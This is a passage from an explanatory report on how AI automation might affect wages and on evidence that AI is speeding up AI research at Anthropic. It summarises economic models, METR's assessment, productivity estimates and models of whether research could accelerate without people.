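In these simulations, the size of the loss is much less certain than its direction. Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital and a worker are equally good at every task machines can do, so workers cannot gain by moving to tasks that are expensive for machines to do. The economist Philip Trammell also argues that data on today's economy cannot show how much a worker would add to output once machines were perfect substitutes. He compares adding robots to adding people, which need not change wages if the supply of tools grows in step with the population. In his model, wages rise if robots take a lot of capital to build compared with the tools that people and robots use, and fall if robots take little.

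### Work that machines can never do

People find walking and handling objects easy and logic hard, but machines often need far more computation for the physical tasks. This is known as Moravec's paradox. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) builds it into Restrepo's framework. Bara says that Restrepo assumes every task takes the same amount of compute to automate, but Restrepo already lets the amount vary. A high compute requirement only delays automation. People can keep a lasting share of income only if compute stops growing or some essential task cannot be automated.

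**If compute stops growing**, there may never be enough of it to automate all the physical work. Bara's proof of this is close to circular, because it assumes from the start that an efficient economy assigns people to that work. The conclusion is still plausible, and Restrepo's own formula gives a positive labor share whenever compute is capped. The share could be small, though. In the paperwork-and-repairs economy, it would be 3.8% if compute stopped at 10,000 units.

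**If compute grows without limit**, people keep a lasting share of income only if some essential physical task can never be automated. Bara's theorem about a constant labor share applies to this case, although the paper's abstract links it to limited compute. Suppose machines can never do repairs. People are then technically necessary, and they are well paid because their labor limits total output. With a million units of compute, each person earns 50, the labor share stays at 50%, and total output is 10,000. If machines could do repairs, each person would earn only 1, but total output would be 250,100.

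The share stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. If it is below 1, as most evidence suggests, output approaches a ceiling and nearly all income goes to the people doing the task that can't be automated.

The assumption that automating physical work takes infinite compute is hard to defend, since human bodies do this work on a modest amount of energy. A very high compute requirement that lasts for decades is more plausible. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by 22% a year. Machines can take over all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. If compute doubled every year instead, they could take over all the physical work after about 27 years. Bara puts the labor share at zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives about 17% for that year, because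 the share declines gradually even after machines can replace all workers.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that people can have paid work even if machines are better at everything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, from Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion, gives an example. In an hour, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. As long as compute is limited, it makes sense to use it for engineering and have the human see the patient.

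The example also shows that comparative advantage does not guarantee a high wage. The human does a fifth as much doctoring as the machine, so nobody would pay the human more than a fifth of the price of the machine's compute. If that compute can earn $2,000 elsewhere, the most the doctor could earn is $400. If its price fell to $100, the limit would be $20. The doctor has a comparative advantage and a job in both cases. Barnett (2025) argues more generally in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage is compatible with a wage too low to buy enough food.

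Smith replies that compute cannot become too cheap, because a richer society has ever more valuable uses for it. Restrepo's model supports only part of this. As compute becomes abundant, the value of each unit falls and then levels off above zero. It rises continually only if better technology makes each unit more productive.

Firms also might not give people the tasks that suit them best. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps and finds that the cheapest arrangement can give AI a step in which people have the comparative advantage, however large. The result depends on the costs of the neighboring steps. For example, it may not be worth bringing in a person to edit one paragraph in the middle of an automated process.

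*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) argues that some people can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every domain, because they are better at coordinating others. But in one simulation, only these coordinators stay employed as AI improves, and wages fall for both them and the other workers.

### Land, energy and tools

Smith's argument works best when machines are limited by something that people do not need, such as chips. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars still replaced them because the land and human effort needed to keep horses became more valuable in other uses. Smith worries that data centers could similarly bid up the price of energy, and suggests legal limits on how much energy and land they may use.

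Restrepo acknowledges that his wage floor fails if production needs other scarce resources. For example, people in a zone without AGI would need farmland and would have to outbid the machine economy for it. He argues that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages plus the income from scarce resources would still rise. But that total could rise even if wages fell, leaving people who own no land worse off.

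Tools create a similar problem. In one of Trammell's examples, investors can put capital into machines that work alone or into tools that people use. As the machines improve, investors shift capital from the tools to the machines, and wages fall toward zero. If tools and labor matter equally in human work, each doubling of the machines' productivity halves the wage. Wages can still rise if the tools improve as fast as the machines.

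Barnett's model can be used to estimate how much a fixed supply of land would affect wages. If labor (human and machine) and capital both grow n-fold while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of n^−c, where c is land's share of income. If c is 10%, a thousandfold expansion halves wages and a millionfold expansion cuts them by three-quarters. Moderate technological progress could outweigh these losses for a long time.

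Barnett doubts that technological progress could keep wages up forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down. In a purely human economy, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and labor would become scarce. Machines that can replace people remove that floor. Barnett gives a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century. The 20-year estimate allows for the possibility that AGI systems multiply faster than the roads and factories they need. Even if wages fell that far, people could still live well on investments or government payments.

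Korinek and Suh find that a fixed resource can end wage growth even in their most favorable scenario, where some tasks always need people. When minerals or similar inputs receive 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor loses its scarcity premium after 25. A government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, but people would then stay in work by rule or choice, and society would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

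Faster technological progress is the main force that could raise wages. In Restrepo's model, when machines also do science, each unit of compute becomes more productive over time, and wages rise with technology even as labor's share of income tends to zero. Korinek and Suh likewise find that automating research can restart wage growth after wages collapse. Workers whose jobs machines can do may therefore gain a great deal from automating research.

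## How much of AI research is done by AI

Automating research could raise wages even in an economy where machines can do every job, so it matters how far this automation has gone. The most detailed evidence comes from AI research and development (AI R&D), mostly from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. AI's share of the work is different from how much it speeds up research overall. AI could write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up its research much if the bottleneck were elsewhere.

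### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

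METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from sure of this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

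The interval understates the uncertainty, because other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Including them raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR did not test these models. It worked from Anthropic's records and interviews, and Anthropic could decline individual requests (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

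METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the acceleration is 1.9-fold, that help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025.

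Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these judgments. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. One reason to take METR's conclusion seriously is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

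### Other explanations for the acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation for METR's findings. Around 2024, AI companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast at that time, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training method later.

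Data from Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, support the first part of this argument. The best score from any company began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, when AI agents could do little to help with research. The argument could also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since the industry's leader sped up before Anthropic did.

METR partly agrees, because it also thinks non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. The two explanations differ more in what they predict for the future. A one-time improvement in training should produce a faster but steady pace, whereas help from AI should make the pace keep rising as the models improve. A year of data is too little to tell these patterns apart with confidence.

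Pretraining loss could also help. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), following a similar disclosure by OpenAI. If loss began to fall faster in late 2025, reasoning training could not be the direct cause. But loss would not capture any acceleration in reinforcement learning, where AI may be helping a great deal.

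Part of the apparent acceleration could also be a single jump. Early in 2026, Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, which was much stronger than the company's earlier models. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart to show Mythos as a jump followed by a new trend. The new trend is about 1.6 times as steep as the old one, or 1.7 times if it began ten weeks after staff got the model. dprkay concludes that the current rate may well be double the old one, but that 1.5 times better describes much of 2026.

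dprkay also notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring as a major cause. Another favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. Taken together, the evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, while the 80% attributed to AI is an informed guess.

### What Anthropic had told the public

METR also checked Anthropic's claim, in its August 2026 risk report, that AI had sped up its research significantly but still less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed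 readers better than "less than two."

Anthropic has used a doubling of its pace due to AI as an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

Anthropic's earlier evidence was weaker. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and found that a staff survey about the usefulness of Claude Opus 4.6 provided little information about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed that the risk from that model was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

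### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code.

Engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the baseline period, which Anthropic gives as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. The 2024 baseline is more likely to be right. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 in the baseline would produce a smaller multiple. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

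Anthropic reports that many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. It also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded, so this figure is weaker evidence than one based on human review.

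Claude has improved fastest on tasks where someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, in which it receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. The test resembles a real part of AI research, but one where a computer can score every attempt within minutes.

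Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* looks beyond code and proposes public measures of how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate compute. By its index, Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's R&D work, well below the 80% figure for code. Code is a poor stand-in for research because Claude can write a program for a project that a person leads from start to finish. The 26% figure depends on judgments about whether Claude led the work or helped with it, and Claude did most of the rating.

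Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads. Companies usually automate the easiest work first, so progress could slow, though AI models are also improving quickly at harder work.

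### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

In a calculation published in July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used the eightfold rise in code to estimate researcher uplift, or how much more each researcher gets done. Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing. In the simplest version, σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 1, and

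researcher uplift = (code multiple)^β,

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median answer from people Kwa asked, and assumes that AI does not help with anything except coding. The uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The bottleneck arithmetic might suggest that this result depends heavily on σ, since extra code is worth little if coding and other work are strong complements. To check, Kwa uses the general production function and assumes that researchers divide their time in the most productive way. If AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, the researcher uplift U is

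U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)),

and the code multiple is g^σ / U^(σ−1). Setting that multiple to 8 determines both g and U for any given σ.

| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

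The uplift barely changes with σ because a higher σ makes a given coding speedup more valuable but also lowers the speedup needed to explain the eightfold rise in code, and these effects almost cancel out. If σ is low, researchers quickly have all the code they can use and spend their time on other things. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free most of the day for the work that limits them. If σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour would produce as much code.

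The cancellation is partly luck, because the first-order effect of σ disappears when the code multiple equals e², about 7.4, which is close to the 8-fold rise in code output. If code output had risen 30-fold, the same formulas would give an uplift of about 3.5 with σ at 0.5 and 8.5 with σ at 2. As AI writes more code, the uplift will depend more on σ.

The estimated uplift already depends heavily on β. The simplest formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β.

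The calculation also provides some evidence about σ. Jones and Tonetti used 0.3 for tasks across the whole economy. In Kwa's model, that value would mean Anthropic's researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa considers this implausibly low and puts σ at 0.5 or more. It may be higher than in the whole economy because tasks within a single research job are easier to substitute for each other than tasks in different industries. Alternatively, researchers may be spending more time on code than is good for their research, in which case the calculation overstates the uplift.

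### Verbose and barely useful code

One of three objections Kwa takes seriously is that AI may use more lines of code than a person to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.8, useful code has risen only 4.4-fold. Kwa thinks extra lines are unlikely to explain much more of the increase than that, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and output then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the baseline in the next two quarters.

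People also use AI to write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that maps how a project's tasks depend on each other and an entire statistical analysis redone for a single sanity check. Such code has some value, but far less per line than the code researchers used to write.

Kwa's third objection is that the model assumes researchers don't write code when other work would advance their research more, but they may do so because coding has become fun or convenient.

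To allow for some of this, Kwa built a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. Correcting for 1.8-fold wordiness as well lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1. Under more pessimistic assumptions, AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code left after correcting for this is nearly worthless. Useful code has then risen only 2.7-fold, and the simplest formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

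If AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything besides coding, the simplest estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone, but notes that others at METR disagree. A figure between 1.5 and 3 seems reasonable on this evidence, and narrowing it would require internal data on what the new code is for.

### From researcher uplift to overall progress

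Researchers also need compute to run their experiments, so doubling their output does not double the pace of research. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

If AI raises researchers' output 2.83-fold and compute stays fixed, R&D runs 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require raising their output about 3.5-fold.

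This explains how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had increased its pace of progress by "well short of" a doubling while its researchers were getting more than twice as much done. It also casts doubt on a poll from the month before, in which the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift would make R&D 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4.

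Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as AI being as useful as having every employee work four hours for each actual hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. This is a much stronger claim than saying that some tasks now take a quarter of the time, and the essay describes it as very unlikely.

Greenblatt's formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and compute is 1, so enough researcher uplift could make R&D arbitrarily fast. If σ is one half, a 2.83-fold uplift makes R&D only 1.55 times as fast, and no amount of uplift could make it more than 2.2 times as fast without more compute.

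*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and more data. If AI makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, overall progress is about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast.

These results are fairly close to the 1.7 implied by METR's benchmark estimate and its 80% guess. The agreement is mildly reassuring because one number comes from lines of code and the other from test scores. But both have wide error bars, and METR's estimate is for a period several months later, when Anthropic had better models.

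Kwa argues that a modest speedup from AI is less reassuring than it looks, because compute is growing too. Compute roughly triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula speeds up R&D 1.6-fold a year even if researchers get no more productive. If compute grew eightfold and AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, R&D would be about five times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a doubling.

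### Experiments and surveys of developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial, which is more direct evidence than estimates like Kwa's. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, though the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

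The slowdown result is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The gap between perception and reality still matters and is the main reason to be careful with polls like Anthropic's, although developers with more experience of AI may judge its effects better.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI seemed to reduce task time by 18% for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

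METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and the true speedup was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

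Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed may have increased more than value because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building a minor dashboard that would have taken days. Value is closer than speed to what researcher uplift is meant to measure.

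Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. These numbers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Of the seven people METR examined who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions, two had public work it could inspect, and it concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

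### Why progress is getting harder to measure

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on its tests of publicly available models. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure," and much of the difficulty concerns METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two years later.

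METR can only locate a model's limit if the model fails some of its tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the confidence interval for its time horizon was wide, at roughly 5 to 66 hours. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, which is near the top of what it could measure without new tasks. Models with horizons of two days and two weeks could get similar results on such a test.

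The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 models, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid early growth in time horizons.

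The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If it did, that could distort the trend as well.

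Longer tasks would help, but someone has to do them without AI to establish how long they take. Timing a month-long task even once takes a month of someone's work, and METR's follow-up trial suggests that fewer and fewer developers are willing to work without AI. Most tests also use self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check. Choosing which problem to study and recognizing dead ends are harder to score, and Anthropic believes its researchers still have their largest advantage over Claude in these skills.

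## Whether AI research could continue without people

Better AI systems can do more AI research, which produces better AI systems. In each cycle, people still choose the goals, pay for the computers and decide which results to trust. Progress could speed up even while people remained technically necessary, as long as a small, fixed group could direct ever more machine work.

### Research with a clear score

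Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran about the simplest version of an automated research loop in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he left a coding agent to work for two days on the program that trains a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. The same changes made a larger but still fairly small model train 11% faster.

The system, called autoresearch, works because every experiment produces a numerical score. In the version Karpathy released, the agent edits one file containing the model's design and training settings, then starts a five-minute training run. A separate program, which the agent may not change, then measures how well the new model predicts text. According to the explainer *karpathy/autoresearch*, the person still has to design the evaluation and write the agent's instructions.

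Most research questions don't come with a score like this. A quick test on a small model may not show whether a new design will still be better at a thousand times the size, and no simple number measures whether a model gives good advice. Someone has to decide what to measure, and an agent can raise a badly chosen score without making the model any better. Only about one in 35 of the agent's experiments helped, which is a minor problem when a failed run takes a few minutes but a very expensive one when it occupies a large data center for weeks.

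In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. They show that this uneven help can produce a "growth spurt" that fades once the parts of training that AI cannot improve make up most of the cost, as in Amdahl's law.

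People's role therefore varies a lot from one research input to another:

| Input | Is a person still technically necessary? |
|---|---|
| Engineering | Rarely, once someone has specified the task well |
| Ideas | Less and less, since AI can propose many plausible ones |
| Choice of experiments | Yes, when experiments are costly and have no quick score |
| Compute | Not to operate it from day to day, but people still build chips and data centers |
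| Data | Partly: AI can filter and generate data, but experts still supply examples |
| Outside feedback | Yes, when the aim is to be useful to people |

The evidence on AI-generated research ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated them highly compared with human ideas, and another in which AI was weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

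Economists usually describe the production of ideas with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work in the 1990s:

Ȧ = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of the technology, Ȧ is how fast it improves, R is the amount of research, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find. For example, AI companies can remove duplicate text from their training data only once, and then have to look for a less obvious improvement.

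Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ·R^λ·A^(−β). If a fixed team of people does all the research, R stays the same and growth slows as A rises. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A measures how efficiently the software uses them, then doubling A lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. R therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1.

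To see how much this matters, set λ at 0.6 and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | β = 0.4, so r = 1.5 | β = 0.8, so r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

With β at 0.4, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in under eight years, so growth would have to hit some physical limit. With β at 0.8, progress slows but never stops, and software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient without any human help. A slowdown therefore wouldn't show that research needed people.

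Data shortages could slow the loop without moving it across the threshold. AI companies pay experts for training examples, and OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that this source of data will end once AI is better than the experts. If every later step took 50% longer, all the times in the table would rise by half, but each doubling would still take less time than the last when r is above 1. This assumes the slowdown stays constant. If good data got steadily harder to make as AI improved, the effect would resemble a higher β.

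### Estimates of the threshold

The simple equation treats research as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI gets cheaper to run, so a company can afford more copies, and it also learns to do more research tasks. Progress in the model accelerates by itself only if both improvements are fast enough.

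In this model, some tasks always need people. Those tasks limit research output by the same formula as in the workshop example, where all the employees moved to the tasks that machines could not do. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, unlimited AI labor could raise research output about 370-fold if people kept 10% of the tasks, and about 134,000-fold if they kept 1%. People would technically remain necessary, but progress could keep accelerating without more people if their share of the tasks shrank quickly enough.

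Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for AI's growing range of tasks and 1.07 for its falling cost. Progress fades unless both figures exceed 1, and both 95% intervals (0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52) extend below 1. Progress took off in 49% of simulations, but that percentage mostly reflects a lack of data about how fast efficiency is improving. Published estimates of that rate differ tenfold. Progress took off in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

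Cunningham and colleagues start from current productivity instead. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, so that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, so each point must raise it by about 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point, which would raise productivity only 1.5-fold. By this rough calculation, AI was not yet driving a self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. It doesn't rule out one starting soon, because the productivity gain per point has been rising.

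METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is compatible with this. Anthropic was also adding computers and staff, and a company can speed up for a while even if the loop would fade without those additions.

### Whether compute would stop the loop

AI researchers find out what works mainly by training models, so a company with a million AI researchers and no new computers might leave most of them waiting to run experiments. How much this matters depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how fast unlimited labor could make research, assuming that labor and compute start with equal weight:

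| σ | Fastest possible research, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) suggests US manufacturing as a comparison. One study of that sector estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI thinks that, at this value, any acceleration from software alone would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

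Research would not stay at its top speed either, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that when σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because a fixed team of people could then have set off an explosion without AI.

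Compute can determine whether progress accelerates even when σ equals 1 and research has no maximum speed. Progress then accelerates only if λ times labor's share of research exceeds β. In the example that sped up, λ was 0.6 and β was 0.4. If labor's share is 55%, as in Greenblatt's formula for R&D speed, the product is 0.33, which is below β, so progress slows.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. These four companies did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, well above 1.

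Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage, yet companies did not shift their spending toward researchers. With this measure, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. The true value cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

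Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. Both use only 27 observations, one per company per year, and assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that year in which experiments took 90% of R&D compute and final training runs took 10%. An error in the ratio would cancel out if it were the same factor every year, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong because it treats the number of large experiments as constant.

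Forethought argues that σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, higher than most estimates for the wider economy. Those estimates describe what happens when firms add more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same computers.

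A skeptic can object that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms do not increase the number of those experiments. Forethought answers that the number the world could run has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This is good evidence against a hard limit, although research teams grew enormously over the same period, which may have compensated for having fewer experiments. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

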